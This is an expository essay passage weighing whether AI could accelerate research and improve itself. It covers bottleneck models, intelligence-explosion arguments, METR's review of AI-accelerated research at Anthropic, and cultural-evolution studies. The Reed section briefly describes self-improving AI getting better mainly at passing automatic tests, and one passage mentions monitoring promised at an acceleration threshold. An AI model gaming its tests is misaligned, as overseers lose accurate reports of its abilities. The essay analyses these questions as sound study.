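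The elasticity can also change as technology turns physical tasks into virtual ones. Video calls replaced some business travel, and computer simulations replaced some crash tests. Körding and Marinescu accept that this may continue, which would make intelligence a better substitute for physical work. Their model describes what follows from a given elasticity, but it can't be used to predict how far inventors will change it.

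### Are thinking and experimenting complements in research?

The economist Benjamin Jones (not Chad Jones, whose growth estimates came up earlier) applies the same kind of function to research in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He divides a research project into many tasks, some done by people and others by machines, which include microscopes and telescopes as well as computers. A research team spends a fixed budget on the mix of tasks that brings the fastest progress.

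Jones thinks research tasks are complements. In 2019, he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor analysed hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found an elasticity below 1 in all of them, with a median of about one half, as in the worked case above. They estimated it from differences between the people on research teams, so the figure may differ when a machine replaces a person or a calculation replaces an experiment.

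With an elasticity of one half, research works like the earlier example of summarising and pipetting, in which the times for the steps add up. In rich countries, about a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. Suppose all of it pays for machine tasks, and that these suddenly become infinitely productive. Two things happen:

1. The steps that took up a third of the time now take none, which makes progress 1.5 times as fast.
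2. The team can spend the money it saves on the remaining tasks. Their budget grows by half, which speeds up progress by another factor of 1.5.

Together these make progress 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as fast, and improving the machines further can't raise that limit. If AI can do only half of the machine tasks, because the rest need equipment such as centrifuges and particle accelerators, the limit falls to 1.44 times.

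The limits are much higher if AI also takes over the work of human researchers. The table gives the maximum speed-up when AI is infinitely good at everything it does. Jones gives several of these figures, and the others follow from his formula.

| Share of researchers' current tasks that AI takes over | Limit if AI does all the machine tasks | Limit if half the machine tasks still need today's equipment |
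|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times | 1.44 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 2.25 times |
| 50% | 9 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 225 times | 18 times |
| 100% | No limit | 36 times |

The range of tasks AI can do therefore matters more than how well it does each one. An AI that is good at 90% of researchers' work can speed up progress more than an infinitely intelligent one that can do only a quarter of it. Even when AI replaces every researcher, as in the last column, equipment limits the speed-up to 36 times.

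The table also helps locate the disagreement with Amodei, who expects biology to advance about ten times as fast. In Jones's model, that requires AI to take over slightly more than half of researchers' tasks if it can also do all the machine tasks, and about 78% if half of the machine tasks still need today's equipment. Amodei assumes that AI will perform, direct and improve nearly everything biologists do, partly by controlling laboratory robots. Jones's bottlenecks are compatible with his forecast if he is right about that, but not if AI can't do most laboratory work.

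Jones supports his view with the history of computing. His computer does in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate. This is good evidence that improving one task enormously achieves little when the others stay the same. Jones's own table of possibilities suggests that it is weaker evidence about AI that improves many tasks at once. The remaining problems in economics may also have become harder in the meantime, which would make the comparison less clear.

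How much these constraints hold back discovery will differ between fields. Pure mathematics is almost entirely thinking, so Jones expects a superintelligence could speed it up enormously. The mathematical results of 2026 fit that expectation. In drug development and particle physics, where experiments make up much of the work, he thinks the speed-up could be modest. Slow progress in one field may then hold back progress in another. For example, a cure for cancer would add fewer years to life if heart disease and dementia remained as common.

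But a modest speed-up could still make people much richer in the long run. Living standards multiply by about 15 in 150 years if growth is 1.8% a year, and by nearly 50 if it is 2.6%.

### How much can a mind infer from very little data?

A more intelligent scientist might also need fewer experiments. Suppose one of 1,024 explanations is true, all seem equally likely, and each experiment takes a month. Someone who tests one explanation at a time will need about 500 experiments on average, which will take more than 40 years. Someone who can design experiments that each rule out half of the remaining explanations will need only ten, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If each experiment can be designed without knowing the results of the others, ten laboratories can run them all at once and finish in a month.

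Even the best scientist needs at least ten yes-or-no experiments on average, because each one provides at most one bit of information. We don't know how far human scientists are from this minimum.

Yudkowsky thinks people are extremely far from learning all they could from their data. In his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), people receive a signal from space at one bit per second. Within five hours they notice that it roughly repeats after 16,384 bits. When they split it into groups of 32 bits, the first group differs from the second in only 7 bits and from the 513th in only 6, while two random groups would differ in about 16. They infer that the signal is a picture with 512 points per row, where each point resembles its neighbours. Yudkowsky suggests that a large team of physicists and cryptographers could work out something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from the first frame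 or two.

Yudkowsky then makes the bolder claim that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. It might not prefer Einstein's theory to Newton's simpler one, but it would be considering both.

The blogger titotal disputed this claim in 2023, using simulated images of an apple and of grass. Suppose the apple has fallen 0, 5 and 20 centimetres in three frames taken a tenth of a second apart. It fell 5 centimetres in the first interval and 15 in the second, so it is speeding up. But constant acceleration can fit any three positions, so testing whether the acceleration is constant requires a fourth frame.

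General relativity is far harder to detect. If we fit Newton's and Einstein's theories to the same local strength of gravity, their predictions for a one-metre fall differ by about 10⁻¹⁶ metres, which is much less than the width of a proton and too small for any webcam to record. Newton's theory also takes fewer lines of code, so a learner that favours short explanations would have no reason to prefer Einstein's.

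Most of the data in a photograph records details like the texture of the grass, which fit either theory equally well. This weakens the reply that a photograph can hold several megabytes, while a program for general relativity might take less than a kilobyte. The learner would also have to work out that it was looking through a camera at an apple on a planet, and a full description of those facts is probably longer than the laws of physics.

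Yudkowsky's claim is true but trivial for Solomonoff's ideal predictor, because the predictor's list of programs includes general relativity before the first frame arrives. A real machine can consider only some of the possible theories, and an apple gives it little reason to choose general relativity. Einstein had better clues, because experiments had suggested that light travels at the same speed for all observers, and astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts.

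However, the Mercury example supports Yudkowsky's more general point. The measurements were available for 56 years before anyone found the theory that explained them, and a more intelligent physicist might have found it sooner. Extra intelligence can replace new experiments when the existing data already favour one theory and nobody has noticed, but not when two theories predict the same results to within the accuracy of the instruments. Amodei's particle physicists seem to be in the second situation, which is why they want a bigger accelerator.

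### Why has faster coding produced few extra releases?

Programming needs little equipment, so AI should face fewer physical bottlenecks there than in biology. Even so, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, while software releases rose by only 30% and downloads didn't increase to match.

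A simple calculation shows how a bottleneck could produce these figures. Suppose that a release consists of stages that follow one another, and that AI makes the coding stage 2.8 times as fast. If coding used to take 36% of the total time, the number of releases rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{0.64 + 0.36/2.8} \approx 1.30.$$

Even instant coding would then increase releases by only 56%. The true share may differ, because 180% is the top of the range and some of the extra activity may have produced unneeded code.

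Whether such a limit would last depends on what the other stages involve. Programmers also have to decide what to build, review one another's code and test the result. These are mostly thinking tasks, so AI could take over more of them, and firms could reorganise their work around faster coding. Factory owners made a similar adjustment to electricity. Many first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor, and saw the main gains only when they rearranged their factories around many small ones. The gap between coding and releases therefore looks more like slow adjustment than a permanent limit.

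The gap between releases and downloads may last longer, because people have limited time to try new software and a new app often takes its users from an old one. But downloads are an imperfect measure of value. If AI helps a firm improve an app, people who already have it benefit without downloading anything new.

Earlier studies of AI at work found a similar pattern. Körding and Marinescu cite experiments in which AI raised productivity on particular tasks by 15–56%, and a Danish study in which workers who used chatbots saved only about 3% of their time. In an American survey from late 2024, AI users reported saving 5.4% of their working time, or 1.4% when averaged across all workers. Körding and Marinescu consider these results consistent with saturation. But the average across all workers was lower mainly because many of them weren't using AI, and the tools in these studies were much weaker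 than the coding agents of 2026.

Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by following firms for several years. If slow adjustment is the main problem, firms that automate reviewing and testing should start releasing much more software than their rivals. If releases level off at those firms too, the remaining bottleneck is probably something that better AI can't easily replace, such as customers' attention or the time people take to agree on what they want.

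## Does using intelligence to build greater intelligence run into diminishing returns?

Unlike biology, AI research can use what it produces in the next round of research. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can. Those could design better ones still, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

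The argument is weak because "better" could mean ten times better or 1% better. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing premise, which he called the proportionality thesis. As quoted in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), the thesis is that an increase in a designer's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems that designer can build.

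Even if every machine designs a better one, as Good said it would, intelligence explodes only if the gains don't shrink too quickly. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% more intelligent. If every later generation also gains 10%, the 73rd successor is more than a thousand times as intelligent as the first machine. But if each percentage gain is nine-tenths of the one before (10%, 9%, 8.1% and so on), intelligence never reaches three times its starting level.

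Chalmers defended the thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. He argued that their abilities differed by a fairly small amount, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the start of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, so the example may reflect a particular skill rather than intelligence.

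### A simple model of self-improvement

Let *I* be the ability of an AI system that improves itself, and suppose that its rate of improvement is a power of its current ability:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I^{p}.$$

If ability starts at 1, the solution is

$$I(t) = \left[1 + (1-p)\,t\right]^{1/(1-p)} \ \text{ for } p \neq 1, \qquad I(t) = e^{t} \ \text{ for } p = 1.$$

An exponent of 1 corresponds to the proportionality thesis if every generation takes equally long to design. Each equal percentage gain takes longer than the last if the exponent is below 1, and less time if it is above 1, in which case ability in the model becomes infinite after a finite time. Something the model leaves out, such as a shortage of chips, would stop any real machine before then.

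Ed Felten proposed a slower possibility in 2018 on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Over more than 30 years, computers and chess algorithms improved exponentially, but computers' chess ratings rose in a straight line. Felten argued that if designing machines is like chess, the rate of improvement grows only as the logarithm of ability. The table adds 1 to that logarithm because the machine starts with an ability of 1, whose logarithm is zero, and would otherwise never improve.

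| Rate of improvement | Ability after 10 time units | Ability after 100 time units |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (a straight line) | 11 | 101 |
| Logarithmic, 1 + ln *I* | 35 | about 620 |
| Exponent of 0.5 | 36 | 2,601 |
| Exponent of 1 | about 22,000 | about 3 × 10⁴³ |
| Exponent of 2 | infinite after 1 unit | – |

Felten's logarithmic case and the exponent of 0.5 look almost the same at first. But between 100 and 1,000 time units, ability grows 97-fold with the exponent of 0.5 and only about 14-fold in Felten's case, which is not much more than the tenfold growth of a straight line.

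Felten's conclusion depends on how we measure skill at chess. If we measure it by points won for each point lost, which rise roughly as the square root of computation, the exponent is 0.5 and growth is much faster than under Felten's measure. Neither measure leads to an explosion, though. Felten argued only that people who predict an explosion have to explain why machine design doesn't resemble chess. He didn't claim to know that it does.

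The length of each time unit in a growth model matters as much as the exponent. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing exponentially at 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, which is too slow to be called an explosion.

### Yudkowsky's evidence from human evolution

Yudkowsky compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others. The reaction grows if *k*, the average number of further splits each one causes, is above 1, and dies away if *k* is even slightly below 1. In the first controlled chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes until the physicists shut it down. Yudkowsky uses the comparison to explain what a threshold is, not as evidence that AI has one.

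He then sets out three positions. In an "intelligence fizzle", the returns to thinking are logarithmic, so reinvesting them achieves almost nothing. With logarithms to base 10, for example, 1,000 units of work yield a gain of 3, and adding those 3 units to the work raises the gain only to 3.0013. In an "intelligence combustion", AI gradually speeds up the world economy, much as earlier inventions did. In an "intelligence explosion", the position Yudkowsky defends, an AI improves its own software and hardware so quickly that it outpaces the rest of the economy.

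His main evidence for strong returns is human evolution. Evolution took roughly two million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early ape-like ancestor, to *Homo erectus*, and slightly less to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans. If each gain in intelligence had been exponentially harder to find than the last, the second step should have taken far longer.

This matters because natural selection didn't get better at designing. If a designer of fixed ability can keep making equal percentage gains in equal times, a designer whose ability grows with each gain should make them faster and faster. In the model, that means an exponent above 1.

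But Yudkowsky himself calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". Nobody has a scale for checking that the second step was as large as the first. Selection for intelligence may also have been stronger during the second step, as our ancestors came to rely more on tools and on one another. And the fossil record stops at humans, so we can't use it to judge how hard the next step would be.

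Yudkowsky also argues that people have never been able to use their discoveries to improve their own brains. Farming, science and computers all made humanity richer without giving anyone faster neurons or a better learning algorithm. An AI could use its discoveries to improve its own thinking, so he expects it to grow much faster than we have.

Someone who favours combustion can reply that people did reinvest, by building computers and training more scientists, and that the world economy still grew only roughly exponentially. Yudkowsky would answer that these investments left the brain itself unchanged. We can't tell from human history whether changing the brain would have led to faster growth, because no mind has redesigned itself.

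### Thorstad's case against an explosion

Thorstad argues that predicting an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. People who predict one typically expect machines to become hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as humans, which would require growth to stay fast over a huge range. He points to a 1960 model that described earlier population growth well and predicted that the world's population would become infinite in 2026. But growth then slowed, and he cites a projection that the population will level off at around 11 billion.

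His central objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish to catch go first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s the same amount produced less than one. In rich countries, spending on agricultural research rose by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet crop yields grew more slowly.

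Thorstad's most relevant example is computer chips. Bloom and his co-authors (2020) found that doubling chip density took eighteen times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, which means research productivity halved about every ten years. Thorstad thinks AI researchers would face the same problem as human ones, because the remaining ideas are harder to find no matter who is looking.

He also expects bottlenecks, such as the time it takes to mine materials and build chip factories. Finally, he doubts that intelligence grows as fast as hardware improves. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers have become 33 million times as intelligent.

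Good ideas probably become harder to find in AI research, as Thorstad argues, but that alone doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. Chip density kept doubling because companies hired far more researchers. They had to recruit and pay those researchers, whereas an improved AI can itself do research.

Nick Bostrom, another philosopher who has defended the idea of an explosion, expresses the contest as a fraction:

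$$\text{rate of improvement} = \frac{\text{research effort}}{\text{difficulty}}.$$

Suppose an AI's ability doubles in the first year, and each doubling makes the next three times as hard. If each doubling also lets the AI do four times as much research per month, the second doubling takes nine months and the third about seven. If this pattern continued, all further doublings would happen within four years of the start. If each doubling only lets the AI do twice as much research per month, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, even though the difficulty grows at the same rate.

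Thorstad's evidence therefore concerns only the difficulty of research. His stronger point is that effort would have to grow faster than difficulty through many doublings, and nobody has shown that it would. But he concedes that rising difficulty may not seriously slow research that goes only slightly beyond current knowledge. A short burst of progress could still matter a great deal if it began with machines already as capable as leading scientists.

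### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

To make this contest measurable, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) start with algorithmic efficiency, *A*, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, instead of measuring intelligence directly. If a new method halves the computing power needed to train an equally capable model, efficiency doubles. By one simple measure, it rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

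Better efficiency affects the speed of later progress in two ways. It changes how hard the next improvement is to find, and it produces more capable AI, which helps with the research. Cunningham and his co-authors measure both effects with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. Progress keeps accelerating, even with no extra staff or computing power, if

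$$\varepsilon_{\text{direct}} + \varepsilon_{1} \times \varepsilon_{2} > 1.$$

The first term is the direct effect of efficiency on the speed of progress. The other two describe the loop through AI, where ε₁ is the effect of efficiency on AI capability and ε₂ is the effect of capability on the speed of progress. If the direct effect is 0.4, ε₁ is 0.5 and ε₂ is 0.8, the total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, so growth gradually slows. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and ε₂ rises to 1.4, the total becomes 1.1 and growth speeds up. This total plays the same role as the exponent *p* in the simple model.

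The elasticities can also change over time, so an intelligence explosion could begin and then stop. The feedback loop could weaken if computing power for experiments or good data runs short, or if AI helps with some parts of research but lacks the judgement for others.

Cunningham and colleagues applied the condition using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They estimate that progress would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain has been 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Compounded over ten points, that would make research about 2.4 times as productive, short of the roughly four times needed.

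On these numbers, the feedback was real but not yet self-sustaining. Cunningham and his co-authors call the calculation tentative, partly because it relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers. They also think the 9% figure has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

In June 2026, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an account of how far it had handed its own research to its Claude models. The company reported that a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day to its software as in 2024. It warned that this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since more code isn't necessarily better code. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if the new code was as good as the old, the figure would still mean researchers had become more than twice as productive,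 though some of his colleagues disagree.

In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it gave a central estimate of just under two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

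METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It published the results in November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The table compares the main figures from Anthropic and METR.

| What someone measured | Increase | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Code added per engineer per day, spring 2026 compared with 2024 | 8 times | Self-reported by Anthropic |
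| Productivity of staff using the best internal model, compared with no AI | about 12 times | Self-reported by staff in informal polls and interviews |
| Growth in benchmark scores since October 2025, compared with before | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) | METR's analysis of Anthropic's test results |
| Overall pace of improvement | about 2 times (range 1.3–3) | METR's judgement, based partly on secret evidence |

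METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from a faster increase in the computing power used for training. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that new staff, new data or a single breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but METR thinks none of them can explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for a rise to about 1.7.

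Outsiders can't check the 80%, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that publishing this evidence would have given other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much".

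Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, so it could gain from looking close to a breakthrough. But the company had promised stronger security and monitoring by the time AI doubled its pace, which gave it a reason to report slower progress.

Sources disagree about whether it had reached that point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in July. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks they have crossed it, although she did not work on the assessment or see the secret evidence. Before its share sale, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

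### Why a twelvefold gain in productivity might only double the pace

People often misjudge how much AI helps them. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, but the trial is a good reason not to take the twelvefold figure literally.

If it were accurate, it would imply steeply diminishing returns to research effort. Multiplying effort by 12 would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, so each doubling of effort would add only about 16% to the pace. This is a rough calculation, since the twelvefold figure describes only staff using the newest model and the figure for pace covers a whole year.

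Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, starts from the same diminishing returns but draws a more alarming conclusion. AI speeds up research but doesn't directly supply more chips or data, so if overall progress has doubled anyway, AI must have sped up the research far more than twofold. Both readings can be correct, because AI can make research much faster even if each extra unit of research achieves less.

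The doubling also doesn't show that progress has become self-sustaining. That would require acceleration without growth in staff or computing power, and Anthropic was still adding computing power. METR ruled out a faster increase in training computation as the cause, but it didn't observe what would happen if the increase stopped. A company could test this by giving each generation of its AI the same amount of computing power and recording how quickly it improved the training methods.

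Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. As with Chalmers's example of Turing, the objection is that one year of rapid growth is a small part of the curve. But sceptics can't point to a slowdown either. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15–30% in 2026.

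The *Technical primer* published by the UK government's AI Security Institute at the end of November explains that humans still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that adding more AI agents will produce more repetition and waste, so progress will be closer to linear than exponential. If AI also set the priorities, that would remove one bottleneck, but the waste might remain.

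### Would better AI researchers make AI better at everything else?

METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where a test can check the answer. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automated researchers would soon run out of such tasks. Programmers have left an enormous record of finished code to learn from. There is no similar record of how people negotiate with an armed group or raise money for a company, and a more efficient learner wouldn't help without that data.

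Reed thinks simulations wouldn't solve the problem, because the AI couldn't check them against reality. He points out that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming test. An AI that used tests like this to improve itself could appear to be approaching superintelligence while mostly getting better at passing tests. Cunningham and his co-authors similarly distinguish "narrow" progress in AI research from "broad" progress in economically useful work, and they allow that only the narrow kind might accelerate.

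The argument is strongest for tasks that depend on what people want, since a company can't learn how customers will respond to a product that none of them has seen. It is weaker for mathematics, where a computer can check a proof without data from the outside world. Reed also accepts that AI could gain the missing experience by working throughout the economy. That would take longer than improving inside a data centre, but every firm that used the AI could add to what it learned.

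## Did human progress come from better brains or from tools and culture?

Nobody could read, fly or cure an infection 20,000 years ago, although people's brains were at least as large as ours. Some writers conclude that human power grew because people improved their tools, languages and institutions and passed them on. They argue that if we achieved so much without better brains, better brains may be worth less than we tend to think.

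Chollet goes furthest in his 2017 essay, where he argues that most of our intelligence lies outside our brains. In passages quoted in MIRI's reply, he calls brains "modules in a cognitive system much larger than ourselves", which also includes books, computers and institutions. He imagines a gifted person 10,000 years ago who never learned to read and spoke one language of fewer than 5,000 words, and argues that most of that person's potential would have gone unused. He thinks our surroundings still limit us more than our brains do, and therefore expects an AI with a superhuman brain, living in a human body in today's world, to achieve no more than a clever person. In 2026 he made a separate claim, that intelligence has an upper bound.

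The philosopher Magnus Vinding makes a weaker claim. He accepts that brains may be the most important single bottleneck to progress, but thinks energy, manufacturing and many other things matter about as much. He points out that computers have far outdone people at arithmetic and memory for decades, yet world economic growth fell from over 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s. Slower population growth explains almost one percentage point of that fall, and arithmetic is a small part of what brains do, so the slowdown is weak evidence about AI.

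The science fiction writer Ted Chiang used a similar argument against the idea of an intelligence explosion in a 2021 New Yorker essay, which Olsen summarises in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*. Chiang agrees that self-improvement happens, but only "at the level of human civilization as a whole" (quoted in the blog post *Until Its Time Comes*). For example, inventing a better way of writing numbers doesn't make the inventor cleverer, but it lets everyone who learns it do sums that used to need an expert.

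In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue for focusing on power, the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. By that standard, modern people are already "superintelligent" compared with their ancestors, despite few biological differences. Unlike Chollet, Narayanan and Kapoor expect machines' capabilities to keep rising indefinitely. But they count AI as a tool, so they compare it with people who use AI rather than with people working alone. They doubt that AI will be far ahead of people who use it, except in a few areas, such as chess, where speed matters.

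All these versions explain the past without better brains, but that doesn't show that better brains would make little difference. Suppose a farm's harvest triples over 30 years while rainfall stays the same. Something else, such as fertiliser, must have caused the increase. The farmer would still be wrong to conclude that rain doesn't matter, because a wetter year could change the harvest.

### Have brains really stayed the same?

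The oldest known fossils of our species are about 300,000 years old and come from people whose brains were already as large as ours but less round. The modern shape appeared gradually, between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Brains may have shrunk slightly since then, and genes that affect the brain have kept changing, so it is only approximately true that human brains have stayed much the same.

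Living people provide the best evidence that humans had the same intellectual potential as us tens of thousands of years before anyone could write. The ancestors of Aboriginal Australians and Europeans separated around 50,000 years ago or earlier. Children from both populations become doctors, engineers and programmers when they have the schooling, so their common ancestors probably had the same potential.

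A modern brain is also of little use without the right knowledge. In 1861, the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved beside Cooper Creek in central Australia, where the Yandruwandha people had long found plenty to eat. The explorers ate nardoo, a fern the Yandruwandha also ate, but seem to have prepared it wrongly, leaving in a substance that destroys vitamin B1. They were no less intelligent than the Yandruwandha, but they lacked the knowledge of how to prepare nardoo that the Yandruwandha had passed down. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

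### What can toddlers do that apes can't?

If culture explains so much of human progress, human brains may be special mainly because they are good at learning from other people. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested this against the idea that humans have more general intelligence than apes. If general intelligence were the difference, young children should beat apes by a similar margin at every kind of task. If humans are specialised for social learning, young children should be ahead only on social tasks and should gain most of their other advantages later, from what others teach them.

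The researchers gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or reaching one with a stick. The other six were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution. Children and chimpanzees both got about 68% of the physical trials right, compared with 59% for orangutans. On the social trials, children got about 74% right and both ape species got 33–36%.

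In one task, toddlers copied how the experimenter opened a plastic tube with a treat inside, while apes tried to bite or break it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Cultural intelligence’ gives toddlers advantage over chimps*. Herrmann concluded that the children "were not more intelligent but had stronger social cognition".

The primatologists de Waal, Boesch and Horner (2008) argued in *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes* that the tests were unfair because the children sat with a parent, heard spoken instructions and dealt with a member of their own species. The apes had none of these advantages, which should matter most on social tasks. Herrmann's team replied that the children had been shyer with the experimenters than the apes were, and that within each species, individuals who were more at ease did no better on the social tasks. Nervousness is therefore an unlikely explanation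 for the apes' lower social scores, but apes may still find human gestures harder to read than those of other apes.

The result for physical tasks is harder to interpret. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (2012), Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer gave the tests to 18 macaques and baboons, whose results were largely comparable to those of apes. Yet a chimpanzee's brain is more than twice the size of a baboon's. Either the extra brain tissue does little for these skills, or the tests are too crude to detect what it does. In that case, they could also have missed a difference between children and chimpanzees.

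Age also complicates the comparison, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average and nearly adult, while the children had most of their development ahead of them. A ten-year-old child would easily beat a chimpanzee on tests of physical reasoning, but we can't tell from the experiment how much of that later advantage comes from culture and how much from continued brain growth.

### Can people improve a tool without understanding it?

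Culture can accumulate only if people preserve useful changes and add to them. One theory is that each generation understands its tools well enough to improve them. Another is that people copy whatever works best, make small changes and keep the ones that work, often without knowing why.

In *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) compared the two theories using a wheel that rolled down a sloping track. The wheel had a movable weight on each of its four spokes, and participants tried to make it reach the bottom as fast as possible. They worked in chains of five, and each person saw some of the previous person's wheels and their speeds.

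Two things affect the wheel's speed. The first is how far the weights are from the hub. For a wheel of mass *M* and radius *R* that rolls without slipping down a slope of angle θ, the acceleration is

$$a = \frac{g \sin\theta}{1 + J/(MR^2)},$$

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. *J* is the moment of inertia, which measures how hard the wheel is to spin. If all the weight is at the rim, *J* equals *MR*² and the acceleration is half of *g* sin θ. If all the weight is at the hub, *J* is zero and the acceleration doubles, so the wheel finishes in about 71% of the time. The second factor is balance. A wheel that is slightly heavier on one side can get an extra push at the start.

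The researchers also showed participants ten pairs of wheels, five testing each factor, and asked which wheel in each pair would be faster. Wheels became faster along the chains, but participants' understanding did not improve. According to Derex and colleagues, most people came up with a simple theory about one factor and ignored the other. When they could pass their theories on, the next person explored fewer kinds of wheel, so a predecessor's explanation could hinder understanding.

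Alex Mesoudi, one of the researchers, warns in the University of Exeter's *Wheel engineering* (2019) that archaeologists can't safely infer from a complex ancient tool that its makers were good at reasoning or planning, because many generations of small improvements could have produced it.

But in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, the cognitive scientist Olivier Morin notes that the participants avoided changes that made the wheel worse in every way. He thinks imperfect understanding is still understanding. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution* reports that understanding did help people improve the wheel in another experiment with the same set-up. In the basket-making study *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, even people who worked alone made usable baskets and improved them, which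 the paper attributes partly to reasoning about cause and effect.

The wheel is also unusually easy to improve by trial and error. If each of four weights can go in ten positions, there are only 10,000 possible wheels, and a participant can change one weight and see the result within seconds. A jet engine has thousands of parts, and most random changes would stop it working. Copying and tinkering may explain how people developed good bows and canoes, but engineers rely on theory to design something like a jet engine.

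### What happens to skills in a small population?

If technology depends on people learning from one another, a society might lose tools when it has too few people to learn from. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in 2004 that this happened in Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, about 4,000 people lived there and had one of the simplest toolkits anthropologists have recorded. They had no boomerangs or bone tools and didn't catch fish, though their ancestors had made bone tools and eaten fish until about 3,500 years ago.

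Henrich's explanation starts from imperfect copying. In his model, everyone tries to imitate the most skilled person. A typical learner falls short of that person by an amount α. Results vary by an amount β, so a few learners match or surpass the expert, by luck or by a useful mistake. The more learners there are, the better the best one is likely to be. In a population of *N* learners, average skill changes in each generation by

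$$\Delta z = -\alpha + \beta\,(\ln N + 0.577).$$

Skill declines if the population is too small for the best learner to make up for the typical loss. The table shows the change per generation, in units of β, for an easier skill (α = 7β) and a harder one (α = 9β). These values are only for illustration.

| Population | Easier skill | Harder skill |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.8 | −3.8 |
| 1,000 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
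| 4,000 | +1.9 | −0.1 |
| 100,000 | +5.1 | +3.1 |

A population of 4,000 would keep improving the easier skill while slowly losing the harder one. Each doubling of the population adds the same amount, about 0.7β, to the change in skill per generation, so each additional person adds less than the one before.

In 2010, the anthropologists Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd looked for the same effect in Oceania. They counted the kinds of fishing tools that ten island societies used around the time of early contact with Europeans. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Larger populations generally had more kinds, and so did islands in frequent contact with others. The difference between Malekula and Hawaii works out to about 24% more kinds of tools for each doubling of population.

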